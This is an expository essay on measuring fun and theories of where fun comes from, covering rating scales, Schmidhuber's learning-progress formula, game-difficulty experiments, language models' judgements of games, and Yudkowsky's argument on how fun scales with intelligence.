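The gap appears in pleasant experiences too. Wirtz and colleagues (2003) asked 41 students about their spring-break holidays before, during and after the trip. The students remembered stronger feelings, both good and bad, than they had reported at the time. Their memories, not their reports during the trip, predicted whether they wanted another holiday like it. The climber with "type 2 fun" may be an extreme case of a common gap between experience and memory.

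Some studies therefore collect both kinds of report. In *Comparison of the effect of self-selected and prescribed moderate-intensity aerobic exercise*, young women rated how they felt "at the present moment" from −5 to +5 at three points in each session. After exercising, they completed an 18-item enjoyment scale.

### Choosing to do it again

Behaviour can show whether people do something for its own sake, which a rating of enjoyment does not. In a 1971 experiment, the psychologist Edward Deci gave 24 students a block puzzle. In each of three sessions, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes, and an observer timed how long each student kept working on the puzzle with no outside reason to. In the second session only, half of the students received a dollar for each puzzle they solved. From the first session to the third, the average time the paid students spent on the puzzle while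 the experimenter was away fell from about 248 seconds to 198, while the unpaid students' average rose from about 214 to 242. Deci concluded that payment had reduced the students' interest, but the evidence was weak because each group had only 12 students.

People also repeat things out of habit, to finish them, or because nothing better is available, and some products hold attention without giving enjoyment. Wanting company is another reason to repeat something. The experiments in *Wanting without enjoying* compared shared experiences with solitary ones and mostly found that sharing did not make them more enjoyable. People still wanted to share them, apparently to feel connected. This is a problem for measuring fun by what people choose. It also casts some doubt on the link Oh and Pham found between connectedness and fun, since that link rested on remembered experiences.

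Asking players to vote on which of two game levels was more fun avoids rating scales altogether, but it only gives an order.

### What a number for fun can mean

The conclusions we can draw from a rating of fun depend on the type of scale. If a child ticks the fourth face for one game and the second face for another, we can't conclude that the first game was twice as much fun. Most researchers still use the distinctions between types of scale that the psychologist S. S. Stevens set out in 1946.

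On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers means anything, as with finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal differences between numbers also represent equal differences in the quantity measured, but zero is arbitrary, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as length or duration, also has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one thing is twice another.

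Suppose three children rate one game 3, 3 and 3, and another 1, 2 and 5. The first game has the higher average, 3 against 2.67. But the top rating, "brilliant", might cover anything from a very good game to the best afternoon of a child's life. If it should count as 10 instead of 5, the second game's average rises to 4.33 and it wins, even though the children gave the same answers. An average of ordinal ratings therefore depends on a guess about the distances between categories.

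Some comparisons hold however we space the categories. Ratings of 3, 4 and 5 beat ratings of 2, 3 and 5 because, with each set sorted from lowest to highest, the first is at least as high in every place and higher in two. The first example fails this test because one game has higher ratings at the low end and the other has higher ratings at the high end.

Researchers can also use medians, which only require ratings to be in order, but medians can hide clear differences between activities. In Read and Horton's second study, the shark game, Top Trumps and bingo all had a median of 4 after play, although the shark game's average was clearly higher.

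| Claim | Scale needed |
|---|---|
| She found this game more fun than that one | Ordinal |
| This game was more fun on average | Interval, unless its ratings are at least as high in every place |
| The second improvement added as much fun as the first | Interval |
| This game was twice as much fun | Ratio |
| This day had more total fun than another of the same length | Interval |
| This party had more total fun than a shorter one | Ratio |

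The last row needs a true zero because extra time adds to the total only if it is better than nothing. Suppose a two-hour party is rated 4 throughout and a three-hour party is rated 3. Multiplying ratings by hours gives 8 and 9, so the longer party has the higher total. On an interval scale we may subtract 2 from every rating, which changes the totals to 4 and 3, and now the shorter party has the higher total. Most fun scales have no obvious zero. The middle Smileyometer face is smiling, and the enjoyment scale from the exercise trial runs from 18 to 126. Someone who answers 4 to every item on that scale scores 72, and someone who answers 2 scores 36, but the first person did not necessarily have twice the enjoyment.

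### Adding enjoyment over time

Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin tried to put such totals on a firmer footing in *Back to Bentham?* (1997). (The philosopher Jeremy Bentham had proposed measuring pleasure by its intensity and duration, among other things.) They assume that each momentary report includes everything that matters about how the moment feels, that a given level means the same thing at different times, and that there is a neutral point at which the experience is neither good nor bad. They then require three things of the total:

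- Adding a neutral stretch of time does not change it.
- Making a moment better never lowers it.
- Replacing one part of an episode with a better part raises it, whatever happens in the rest.

If these hold, the total value of an episode behaves like

V = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

Here u(t) is the reported level at time t, and v converts reported levels into amounts, with the neutral level set at zero.

The conversion rule comes from trade-offs against time. If one minute at level 7 is worth as much as two minutes at level 6, then level 7 should count twice as much as level 6. Applying this rule can change which of two episodes scores higher. Suppose the first has 30 minutes at level 6 followed by 10 minutes at level 7, and the second has 45 minutes at level 6. Multiplying the raw levels by minutes gives 250 for the first and 270 for the second. If level 6 counts as 1 and level 7 as 2, the totals are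 50 and 45.

Someone has to judge those trade-offs, and the cold-water experiment shows that people remembering an episode are bad at taking its duration into account. Kahneman proposes leaving the judgment to an impartial observer who applies the rules consistently. This defines total enjoyment clearly but doesn't make it easy to measure.

The conditions also exclude some things people care about. A holiday that gets steadily better has the same total fun as one with the same moments in reverse. Many people would prefer the first, though they might agree that the amount of fun is equal. Similarly, if Peer enjoys every table leg equally, each one adds the same amount, and the total doesn't reflect what Yudkowsky disliked about the repetition.

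### Comparing people and unlike minds

Comparing fun between people is harder than measuring it in one person because two people may use the same scale differently. In one study that Read and Horton describe, children gave a game an average of 4.6 for enjoyment and adults gave it 3.9. The children may have had more fun, or adults may be less willing to call anything brilliant. The adults rated the game's design higher than the children did (4.8 against 4.5), so they were not reluctant to give high marks in general, but they might still be more reserved about their own enjoyment.

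Shared reference points, such as the stubbed toe, help only if a stubbed toe feels about the same to everyone. Another method sets each person's worst experience at 0 and best at 1, which assumes everyone's best is equally good. These assumptions are at least reasonable approximations among humans, since people have similar bodies and brains and show enjoyment in similar ways. Researchers can also avoid much of the problem by comparing changes within each person.

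We have less evidence for comparing fun between very different minds. A chimpanzee's best day might be better or worse than a human's, and setting both at 1 would assume they are equal. The problem of the top category would be extreme for a mind with a far greater capacity for enjoyment, since its "brilliant" could stand for 10 or 10,000 on our scale. Peer's reports are suspect for another reason, which is that a program that can change what he enjoys could presumably also change what he says about it.

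Even duration can be unclear for a mind running as software. If it experiences ten hours in one hour of clock time, Kahneman's formula gives different totals depending on which we use. Experienced time seems better because the aim is to add up experience, but the three conditions do not require it.

### Whether fun can be quantified at all

Some people would conclude that fun cannot be quantified, because feelings are private and a contented evening and an ecstatic one may be too different to measure in the same unit. McManus and Furnham's five types of fun give this view some support.

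But many decisions do not need a unit. A teacher choosing one game for a class could reasonably pick the shark, because it had the highest average by a wide margin and Read and Horton had also noticed that it seemed the most fun. If one plan gives everybody more of every kind of fun than another, it is better in that respect however we weigh contentment against ecstasy. When the answer is less clear, researchers can try many plausible spacings between the points on the scale and see whether the result changes. Large differences will often remain, but they may not.

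The objection is stronger when a decision involves trade-offs, such as a little more fun for many people against a lot more for a few, or a long mild pleasure against a short intense one. It also affects some of the questions that started fun theory. In 2002, Yudkowsky asked whether each steady increase in fun needs an exponential increase in intelligence. "Steady" means the steps are equal, which requires at least an interval scale. If we know only the order of three levels of fun, we can label them 1, 2 and 3 or, just as correctly, 2, 4 and 8. If intelligence doubles at each step, fun grows more slowly than intelligence under the first labels and at the same rate under the second. The question has no definite answer until somebody fixes the size of the steps, for example by trading them off against time.

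## Modelling fun as learning progress

A child's rating can show that she found one game more fun than another, but not why. The best-developed explanation is that fun comes from learning. According to this theory, a game is fun while the player is getting better at it, and stops being fun when she has nothing left to learn or can't work out how to improve. Psychologists and game designers usually state the idea in words, but the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has given it a formula. He has programmed the formula into machines, and other researchers have compared it with what people enjoy.

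### From flow to mastery

In the 1970s, Csikszentmihalyi interviewed rock climbers, chess players, dancers and surgeons about why they enjoyed what they did. Many described a state he called flow, which he placed between the anxiety of a task that is too hard and the boredom of one that is too easy. A beginner at tennis may be in flow just getting the ball over the net, but she will get bored as she improves unless she finds a better opponent. So flow is related to learning, but it can also occur without it. A pianist might be fully absorbed in a demanding piece she has known for years without getting any better at it.

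The American game designer Raph Koster thinks fun comes from learning. His book on the subject grew out of *Theory of Fun*, his 2003 keynote at a games conference in Austin, and defines fun as "the act of mastering a problem mentally". A reviewer complained that nobody else uses the word this way and labelled Koster's version "kfun". In *Sorts of fun, sorts of kfun?*, Koster replied that by fun he means the positive feedback the brain gives for learning. He separates it from visceral reactions such as vertigo, the emotions of competing for social status, and delight, which he thinks comes from recognizing a pattern. He thinks kfun often accompanies all of these. For example, learning to ride a bike involves learning to interpret the body's signals about balance.

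This reply protects the theory by narrowing what counts as fun. If someone enjoys an activity without learning anything, Koster can call the enjoyment delight or a visceral reaction instead of fun, so the example doesn't count against his claim that fun is learning. To test the claim, we need a measure of learning that doesn't depend on whether anyone had fun.

### Schmidhuber's formula

In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) measures learning by how much a mind shortens its description of what it has observed. He uses the example of Newton's law of gravity. The law is short, and someone who knows it can record the paths of many falling apples in far fewer bits, because they only have to write down where the apples depart from the law.

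The reward for learning between one moment and the next is the old length minus the new one:

r(t+1) = C(p(t), h(≤t+1)) − C(p(t+1), h(≤t+1))

- t counts steps of time.
- h(≤t+1) is the history, meaning everything the mind has sensed and done up to time t+1.
- p(t) is the compressor, the mind's method of describing its history, before the latest learning. p(t+1) is the compressor afterwards.
- C(p, h) is the number of bits needed to describe the history h with the compressor p.
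- r(t+1) is the reward, the number of bits saved.

In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, Schmidhuber (2010) lists "fun" among the names for this reward. He also includes the compressor's length in C, because otherwise a mind could appear to compress its history by storing all of it in the compressor.

Suppose a mind has observed 1,000 bits of data, such as which of two lights came on at each of 1,000 moments.

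| The data | Old length | New length | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pattern the mind is learning | 900 | 600 | 300 |
| Random noise | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A pattern the mind has already mastered | 100 | 100 | 0 |

A pattern the learner has already mastered has the shortest description but gives no reward. Schmidhuber therefore distinguishes beauty from interest. In his view, a proof is beautiful to a mathematician if she can describe it briefly, and interesting only while her description is still getting shorter.

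The two lengths must be measured on the same data. If the mind compared the length of its description of yesterday's 1,000 bits of data with that of today's 2,000 bits, it could seem to have regressed even after learning a great deal.

The total reward is the same whether the description shrinks in one step or several. A mind that shortens it from 900 bits to 600 in one insight gets a reward of 300, and a mind that passes through 800 and 700 on the way gets 100 three times. If the shortest possible description is 400 bits, either mind can get at most 200 more from these data. The theory uses this limit to explain why people tire of a song that never changes.

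Schmidhuber's first version, in 1990, rewarded a machine for its prediction errors, on the assumption that large errors meant there was something to learn. But a machine with that reward can get stuck watching random noise, which it will always predict badly. In 1991 he began rewarding improvement in prediction instead. He later illustrated the idea with a room full of boxes, in which every red box holds a new pattern that is easy to learn and every blue box holds noise. To keep earning rewards for progress, a machine needs to learn to open the next red box. It will also leave a dark room, since it can soon predict the darkness perfectly.

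Bits are an odd unit for fun, though. The digits of π look random, but a very short program generates them. Someone who realizes that a string of 1,000 digits is the start of π saves about 3,300 bits. With a million digits, she would save about 3.3 million bits, but nobody would expect her to have a thousand times as much fun. The formula measures how much someone learns, and we need experiments to find out how learning relates to enjoyment.

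### Why enjoyment should peak at medium difficulty

The formula predicts that people will make little progress on tasks that are very easy or very hard. On a very easy task, the old description is already short, so the learner can't shorten it much. On a very hard task, a much shorter description may exist, but the learner doesn't find a shorter one in the time she has. If progress is higher somewhere in between, and enjoyment follows progress, a graph of enjoyment against difficulty should look like an upside-down U.

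In *Leveling up fun*, Brändle, Wu and Schulz applied this idea to a game in which a machine keeps producing numbers around a fixed average and the player guesses the next one. The machine's variance, or how widely its numbers scatter, sets the difficulty. They simulated a player with a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate with new evidence, and used the change in its estimate as a stand-in for learning. The simulated player moved on when the change fell below 0.5.

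We can reproduce the effect by giving the filter an initial uncertainty (a variance) of 10 about the average and assuming this is about right. If the machine's variance is 0.1, the estimate typically moves by 3.1 after the first number and by only 0.2 after the second, so the player has learned the average almost at once. If the variance is 1,000, the estimate moves by about 0.3 each time, because the player can learn almost nothing about the average from a single number. If the variance is 10, the typical changes are 2.2, 1.3, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, so this machine holds the player's interest the longest.

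The peak depends on the learner. Players who start with different levels of uncertainty will stay longest with different machines, just as an expert prefers harder chess problems than a beginner does. Schmidhuber therefore rejects older attempts to explain beauty by one ideal mixture of the expected and the unexpected.

The prediction that enjoyment peaks at intermediate difficulty also assumes that nothing else people like varies with difficulty, but people like winning, and they win more often at easy games. Flow theory and several theories of curiosity and achievement predict the same upside-down U, so finding one would not show that learning progress causes it.

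### Votes from three video games

To test the prediction on people playing for fun, Brändle and colleagues collected 1,786,424 votes on 261,688 levels of three video games. In Robozzle, players write small programs to steer a spaceship. Trackmania is a racing game, and in Super Mario Maker players run and jump past obstacles. Players build the levels in all three games, so the difficulty varies greatly.

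| | Robozzle | Trackmania | Super Mario Maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 7,994 | 138,662 | 115,032 |
| Votes | 376,341 | 614,770 | 795,313 |
| Measure of difficulty | Players' average rating, from 1 to 5 | The creator's label, from "Beginner" to "Lunatic" | Share of players who tried the level and never finished it |
| Measure of enjoyment | Share of votes that were positive | Number of awards | Share of players who gave the level a star |
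| Upside-down U | Yes | Yes | Only partly |

In Robozzle and Trackmania, a curve that rises and then falls fitted the votes clearly better than a straight line, and a more complicated curve added little. But both games' measures have problems. Robozzle players rated the difficulty themselves, and Brändle and colleagues point out that people may call a level medium because they enjoyed it. Trackmania's measure of enjoyment is a raw count of awards, so medium tracks will collect more awards if more people play them, even if nobody enjoys them more.

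The prediction did less well for Super Mario Maker, which has the best measures. The most difficult levels were unpopular, as expected, but among the easier levels, players seemed to prefer the very easiest. A curve with an extra bend fitted better than a simple upside-down U.

Brändle and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that players' enjoyment depends on their expectations. Each level's creator had put it in one of four difficulty categories, and players gave the most stars to levels that were about as hard as the category suggested. Some other theories predict that people have most fun when they improve faster than expected, which would favour levels that turn out easier than their label. The other explanation is that players like succeeding, but it was impossible to tell from the votes whether they liked success or liked easy levels.

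None of the three games recorded how much any individual learned, so the votes only test the theory indirectly.

### Playing with nothing to gain

To separate these influences, Brändle and colleagues ran two online experiments. People received three dollars for ten minutes, regardless of how or how much they played, and could move on whenever they liked. The researchers treated the time people chose to spend on something as a sign that they enjoyed it.

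Ninety-eight people played the guessing game with machines whose variance ranged from 0.1 to 1,000. They made the most guesses on machines with a variance of 1, and fewer on those with higher or lower variance. They also stayed longer when a machine was about as unpredictable as the ones they had encountered before, which supports the explanation based on expectations.

In the other experiment, 44 people uncovered tiles on a grid, each hiding a number of points. In smooth grids, neighbouring tiles had similar values, so people could learn to predict them, while rough grids were close to random. Brändle and colleagues' simulated learner kept learning longest on grids of medium smoothness, but people uncovered the most tiles on the second-smoothest of seven types. The fall at the smooth end appears in only one type of grid, so this is weak evidence for a peak. Success had a clearer effect,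 as people uncovered more tiles in grids with higher numbers, even though the points did not accumulate and earned them no money. They seem to have liked finding big numbers for their own sake.

In an earlier experiment, Geana and colleagues asked people directly how bored they were, instead of inferring enjoyment from time spent. People guessed numbers from a machine that was fully predictable, one that was fully random, or one that scattered its numbers around an average. They were least bored with the third machine, the only one where learning was possible.

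Another way to test the theory is to stop people from making progress. In 2023, Cutting and colleagues used software that adjusted a game's difficulty and suppressed players' learning progress. They found no relationship between enjoyment and how closely the difficulty matched players' skill. Brändle and colleagues take this as evidence that progress was what mattered. The evidence would be stronger if the same game had shown the relationship when players were free to progress. Without that comparison, the result might just mean that matching difficulty to skill matters less than flow theory claims.

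Schmidhuber proposed a more direct test in 2008. People would try to predict sequences with hidden patterns while reporting how rewarding the task felt. They should report the most reward when their predictions are improving fastest.

### A puzzle experiment that found no peak

Chu, Zheng and Fan, in *What makes people think a puzzle is fun to solve?* (2025), studied Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a small maze. They began with 442 puzzles from a website where players can like or dislike each one. The share of attempts that earned a like was highest for puzzles that players solved 73% of the time, as the upside-down U predicts. But the curve explained only about 1% of the variation between puzzles, and all the measured features together explained about 10%.

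They then gave 250 American adults, most of whom had never played Sokoban, eight puzzles each, with five minutes per puzzle. Half rated how enjoyable each puzzle was and the other half rated how difficult. The results no longer showed an upside-down U. The harder a puzzle was, the less people enjoyed it, with a correlation of −0.95 across the 24 puzzles.

The learning theory can explain this if nearly all the puzzles were too hard for these players. That is plausible, because about two-thirds of the difficulty ratings were 8 or above out of 10, and the experiment may have covered only the downward half of the curve. But the theory is hard to refute when nobody measures learning directly. If researchers can place the peak at any difficulty, they can explain after the fact why fun rose with difficulty, fell with it or peaked in between.

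Whether people had solved the puzzle predicted their enjoyment better than the number of moves they had made. Among people who solved it, enjoyment was higher for those who needed fewer moves, but among people who failed, it was higher for those who had made more. Perhaps the people who kept making moves felt they were making progress, which would fit the theory, or perhaps they kept going because they were enjoying themselves.

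### Judging a game before playing it

People often have to decide from the rules alone whether a game will be fun. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented 121 variants of games like noughts and crosses and asked 246 people how fun each one would be. The game people rated most fun has a five-by-five board, and a player who gets three in a row loses.

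Collins and colleagues think people make these judgements by imagining a few quick games, looking only one move ahead. They proposed that three features of the imagined games would explain much of the variation in the ratings: how evenly matched the players are, how much better a thoughtful player does than a careless one, and how long the game lasts, with medium lengths best. The second is closest to learning progress, because if thinking helps, there is something to learn. But the player may have already learned it. *Generation and Evaluation in the Human Invention Process* (2025) proposes that people who invent games do something similar, thinking of a candidate and then simulating play to estimate how fun it would be.

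Language models can make the same judgements. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models, up to OpenAI's GPT-5, how fun each of the 121 games would be, putting the question to each model 20 times per game. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, generally matched people's judgements better than models that answer directly, but more advanced models were not consistently closer to people. When asked which player was likely to win, GPT-5 came closer than its predecessor o3 to the answer for perfect play but further from what people thought. A model could similarly get better at analysing a game but worse at predicting whether beginners will like it.

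Collins and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of six of the models. At least 95% of the answers mentioned challenge and at least 98% mentioned strategic richness, while 48% to 74% mentioned novelty, depending on the model. These answers resemble Koster's theory, but that may be because the models learned from human writing, including plenty by game designers. A model may also mention a factor without using it.

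Neither the people nor the models had played the games, so these studies concern expected fun, which can differ from the fun people have when they play. Chu and colleagues found that, after some practice at Sokoban, people expected to get more enjoyment from the puzzles that other people expected to be harder. But once people had tried the puzzles, they enjoyed the difficult ones less.

### Comfort, repetition, jokes, sex and company

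Comfort poses little problem for the theory. Schmidhuber counts the pleasure of a hot bath on a cold day, or of a song loved for its link to a first kiss, as an external reward, which a mind can receive in addition to the reward for learning. This matches ordinary speech, since most people would call a bath pleasant but not fun.

The theory has more trouble explaining why people enjoy repetition. It correctly predicts that people don't want to hear a song they have just heard ten times in a row. But Brändle and colleagues give the example of people who solve a Rubik's Cube over and over when they already know how. In a 2022 blog post about a related theory, Koster noted that people pop bubble wrap for much longer than expected, and said he would love to see slot machines explained. A slot machine is close to pure noise, so there is almost nothing to learn from it. The chance of winning money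 could explain why people play, but bubble wrap offers no such external reward. And Peer presumably has almost nothing left to compress by his 162,329th table leg, though he is as absorbed as ever.

Forgetting explains why some repetition is fun. A novel can be fun again after ten years because the reader has forgotten most of it. But under the simple formula, if her description of the plot grows from 600 bits back to 900 as she forgets, that counts as 300 bits of negative fun, and rereading only cancels it out. Real readers don't seem to suffer while they forget. The formula could be changed to ignore losses, but then the best strategy would be to forget everything and learn it again, and a mind that did this would be a lot like Peer.

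Jokes fit the theory better, but only partly. Schmidhuber says that a joke joins familiar ideas in a new way, so that the listener can describe them together more briefly than apart. This explains why a joke is usually less funny the second time. He also compares laughter to the grin he saw in the mirror while learning to juggle, and to his small daughter's grin when she first stood up. But a good filing system also shortens descriptions, probably by more than any pun does, and it isn't funny. The theory needs something else to explain why some discoveries are funny. It also explains little about Huang's examples, in which people laugh because the world has got the better of them.

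In *Fun in class, in sex?*, Koster answers critics who ask why sex is fun if fun comes from mastery. He says that sex offers plenty of skills to master but also involves physical drives that "aren't necessarily 'fun'", and that separating the two would be extremely complicated. Sex probably does have several sources of pleasure, but this makes it useless as evidence for his theory, because he can call whatever enjoyment comes from learning "fun" and attribute the rest to something else.

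Koster treats company in much the same way. Working out where one stands in a group is a complicated problem, so it can be fun. He thinks people also feel pride, protectiveness and pleasure at others' misfortunes, but he doesn't count these feelings as fun. This seems not to explain why an evening with old friends is fun. If people enjoyed company for what they could learn from it, strangers should be more fun than friends, whom we can already predict fairly well. Many people don't prefer strangers at a party, though some do.

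The theory also has to explain learning that isn't fun. Critics asked Koster why students don't enjoy working for top marks. He replied that few classes had kept him at the edge of his ability, and that many make students memorize disconnected facts without showing them the pattern behind them. His reply works for bad classes, but it doesn't cover a woman who realizes that her husband has been having an affair. The late meetings, new shirts and odd phone bills suddenly make sense, so her description of the past year gets much shorter, but she has no fun. Schmidhuber could say that she earns a reward for learning and a much larger penalty for the bad news. But then we could only see the effect of learning where nothing more important is going on, as in a game.

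Learning progress is probably one important cause of fun among several. Success and met expectations affected people's choices even in Brändle and colleagues' very simple games, and Sokoban players may not have liked the puzzles they learned most from. The learning-progress theory still explains a lot, because it predicts that people will be bored by both noise and patterns they have already mastered. It also gives some support to Yudkowsky's view that fun lies between the trivial and the impossible.

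### Whether a machine with this reward has fun

Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Fun and Creativity*, says that the learning progress of a machine's model of the world "is the FUN" of the part that chooses the machine's actions. He and others have built machines that get extra reward for roughly this kind of progress. In several experiments, the extra reward helped the machines reach goals that the researchers had set, although Schmidhuber acknowledges that curiosity makes a machine perform worse in some environments.

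Such a machine meets part of the working definition of fun. It explores without outside reward, and the reward for learning keeps it exploring, which resembles Ridge's causal account of play. It also stays with an activity while it is making progress. But the definition also requires enjoyment, and nothing in the formula implies that the machine enjoys anything. A file-compression program could print the number of bits it had saved without enjoying the result. Brändle and colleagues' Kalman filter stayed with each machine while its estimate was changing and then moved on, much as their participants did, but hardly anybody would say that the filter was having fun.

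A more complex machine might be different. Schmidhuber suggests that consciousness is a by-product of compression. A machine takes part in everything it observes, so it can shorten its record of those observations by creating an internal symbol for itself. He thinks we could call the machine conscious whenever it uses that symbol. If he is right, some of these machines might have experiences, and learning might feel good to them. But having a symbol for oneself seems a long way from feeling anything, since even a spreadsheet can have a cell that refers to the whole spreadsheet.

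The formula also leaves out the unpleasantness of boredom. Schmidhuber's machine receives zero reward in a dark room and leaves because it predicts more reward elsewhere. We can describe all of its behaviour without assuming that it found the room unpleasant.

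## How the supply of fun changes with intelligence

Yudkowsky argued in 2002 and again in 2008 that greater intelligence brings more fun within reach than it uses up. He was addressing the worry that, if fun comes largely from learning, a faster learner should get through it sooner. For example, a mind that sees how a game works after one round has little reason to play a hundred more.

### What a Rubik's Cube uses up

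Yudkowsky's example is a person who has never seen a Rubik's Cube. While solving her first one, she learns about operators, sequences of moves that swap a few pieces and leave nearly everything else in place, and about parity, which makes some arrangements impossible to reach by turning the faces. In *Complex Novelty*, he describes working on a Cube on and off for months as a boy, until a library book helped him discover that it had no solution. Somebody had taken it apart and put it back together in an impossible position.

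A second scrambled Cube may still be hard enough to be fun, but it doesn't teach these ideas again. A larger Cube or a four-dimensional one probably teaches less than the first did. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky imagines that a human would find the four-dimensional version totally new, while a smarter mind would think it had already solved that puzzle.

The number of problems is a poor guide to the amount of fun. A Rubik's Cube has about 43 quintillion arrangements. Someone who solved one every second would need about 1.4 trillion years to get through them all, but she would stop learning much from them within a few weeks.

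Taken alone, this argument implies that smarter minds can have less fun in total. It also implies that Peer should make himself so bad at generalising that every table leg is a new challenge. Yudkowsky offers this solution only as a joke.

### Why a smarter mind might have more to do

Yudkowsky replies that a smarter mind gets bored of any given problem faster but can also take on problems that were once too hard for it. A chimpanzee never gets bored of solving a Rubik's Cube because it can't understand the Cube at all. Learning within one life also makes some problems too easy to be fun and others possible for the first time. Solving a Cube, for example, makes it easier to invent group theory, the mathematics behind the Cube's moves.

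He then compares rates of growth. A string of N bits can take 2^N forms, so each extra bit doubles the number of problems that a mind can represent. Most of those problems are too easy, too hard or too similar to others to be fun. But Yudkowsky thinks there would be plenty left even if the fun ones grew only as N². He is more confident of some steps than of others:

| Step | Yudkowsky's support for it |
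|---|---|
| A smarter mind tires of a given problem sooner | Argument from the Cube |
| Learning some things brings others within reach | Argument from group theory |
| Some insights need a bigger or better-designed brain | Conjecture, "as best I can grasp the Law" |
| No level of intelligence is the highest | Belief, with the argument left for another time |
| Humans have more ways to have fun than chimpanzees, and the gap is more than proportional to brain size | Impression, on which he "could be wrong" |
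| Representable problems grow as 2^N | Mathematics |
| Fun problems grow at least as fast as N² | Assumption, which he thinks very cautious |

In 2002 he went further and suggested that fun space, the set of things a mind can do without boredom, grows exponentially with intelligence. He based this on the step from apes to humans and admitted that he lacked the mathematics to show it.

The step from chimpanzees to humans is weak evidence for any particular rate at which fun space grows with brain size. A human brain is roughly three times the size of a chimpanzee's, so if fun space grew as the square of brain size, humans would have about nine times as much. We have no agreed way to measure fun space, and even if we did, many different curves would fit two species. Culture also accounts for much of the difference. People 50,000 years ago had brains much like ours, but they had no chess, opera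 or group theory.

Even if fun space grows as N², its size also depends on the constant that multiplies N². Suppose a mind stores 10^15 bits, so that N² is 10^30. If fun space contained 10^30 problems, the mind could solve one a second for about 3 × 10^22 years. But fun space could grow as N² and be only a trillionth of a trillionth of that size, in which case it would contain a million problems and the same mind would finish them in less than 12 days.

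### A model of running out

We can test Yudkowsky's reply with a simple model. Suppose that fun space grows as N^a, where N is now any measure of a mind's intelligence, and that the mind uses it up at a rate that grows as N^b. The time until it runs out is the stock divided by the rate, so it grows as

N^a / N^b = N^(a−b)

If a is larger than b, smarter minds take longer to run out. If b is larger, they run out sooner. Here is what happens when a = 2:

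| b | Total fun after N doubles | Time to run out after N doubles | Growth needed never to run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four times as much | Doubles | Steady |
| 2 | Four times as much | Stays the same | Exponential |
| 3 | Four times as much | Halves | Impossible to sustain |

So a smarter mind can run out of fun sooner and still have had more of it. With b = 3, doubling N gives the mind four times as much fun in half the time. The original worry was that smarter minds have less fun in total, and in this model that happens only if a is negative.

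The last column is for minds that keep getting smarter. If we choose units so that fun space is N² and the mind uses up N^b of it each year, new fun replaces what is used up when N grows at a rate of N^(b−1)/2 a year. With b = 1, that is half a unit a year, however large the mind is. With b = 2, the mind has to grow exponentially. With b = 3, a mind that starts at N = 1 would have to become infinitely large within two years, and growing faster wouldn't help, because a bigger mind also uses up fun faster. It could only spread out its fun by learning more slowly than it can.

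Yudkowsky expects the opposite problem. He suspects that people would have to keep getting smarter to make sense of everything they had learned, and would leave each level of intelligence with nearly all of its fun untouched. He compares this to the regret of a computer game player who likes to kill every monster. In the model, this happens only if fun space starts very large or grows faster than the mind uses it up.

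Nobody has measured a or b, and b depends on what we count. Part of b is speed. A mind that thinks twice as fast runs out of fun in half the clock time but the same experienced time. If one of the three powers of N in b = 3 comes from speed, doubling N has this effect through speed alone. It is less clear whether b should include generalisation. If fun space is a stock of problems, better generalisation raises b, because each lesson uses up more problems. If it is a stock of distinct lessons, we have already counted problems that teach the same lesson as one, so we shouldn't also raise b for generalisation.

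If fun space grows exponentially, it eventually outgrows N^b for any fixed b. With fun space at 2^N and b = 3, going from N = 10 to N = 20 multiplies the time needed to exhaust it by 128. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether the number of distinct lessons grows anything like as fast as the number of representable problems.

### Whether humans can already understand everything

Yudkowsky attributes to Egan the view that humans can understand anything understandable. A reasonable argument for it is that a person with enough paper and time can carry out any computation by hand, which a chimpanzee can't. Our ancestors may therefore have crossed a threshold beyond which a mind can understand anything understandable. The chimpanzee's failure with the Cube fits this view as well as it fits Yudkowsky's.

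An example from *Singularity Fun Theory* suggests a reply, although Yudkowsky uses it to make a different point. A woman called Carol works by hand through the steps of a program that is a superintelligence having fun. She soon gets bored, because the steps are repetitive and she can't see the larger patterns they form. So someone can carry out every step of a thought without understanding it. A defender of the view could answer that Carol would find the patterns with enough time and good notes.

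If greater intelligence opens up no new fun, then a = 0 and smarter minds run out faster. The view doesn't require this, because some problems may be understandable to humans in principle but take a thousand years to learn. A smarter mind could understand those in practice, so its fun space could still be larger than ours.

### The Busy Beaver

Deep insights might also run out for every mind. Yudkowsky imagines collecting every idea as deep as parity, then the shallower ones, until the only surprises left are facts such as 845 × 109 = 92,105. He points out that any list of known deep insights must be finite, so its being finite doesn't show that it is complete. He uses the Busy Beaver problem, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, to argue that more deep insights exist.

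The problem concerns Turing machines, simple imaginary computers that move along an endless tape, reading and writing symbols. At each step, the machine's current state and the symbol in front of it determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. Some machines stop and others run forever. The Busy Beaver number S(n) is the largest number of steps that any machine with n states and two symbols can take before stopping, if it starts on a blank tape. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

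No program can compute S(n) for every n. If one could, we could test any n-state machine by running it for S(n) steps, since a machine still running after that will never stop. This would give us a general method for telling whether programs stop, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that none exists. Yudkowsky takes this to suggest an endless series of insights, none of which follows from earlier ones or from any summary a mind could learn. He says a mind with infinite time would see every record-holding machine stop, but could never be certain that the record was final. He calls the argument suggestive but not conclusive.

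His 2008 post says the fifth value is believed to be 47,176,870, which has since been proved. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online group, mostly people with no academic post, decided whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines halts, using Coq, a program that checks proofs. In 1990 the mathematician Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove this value.

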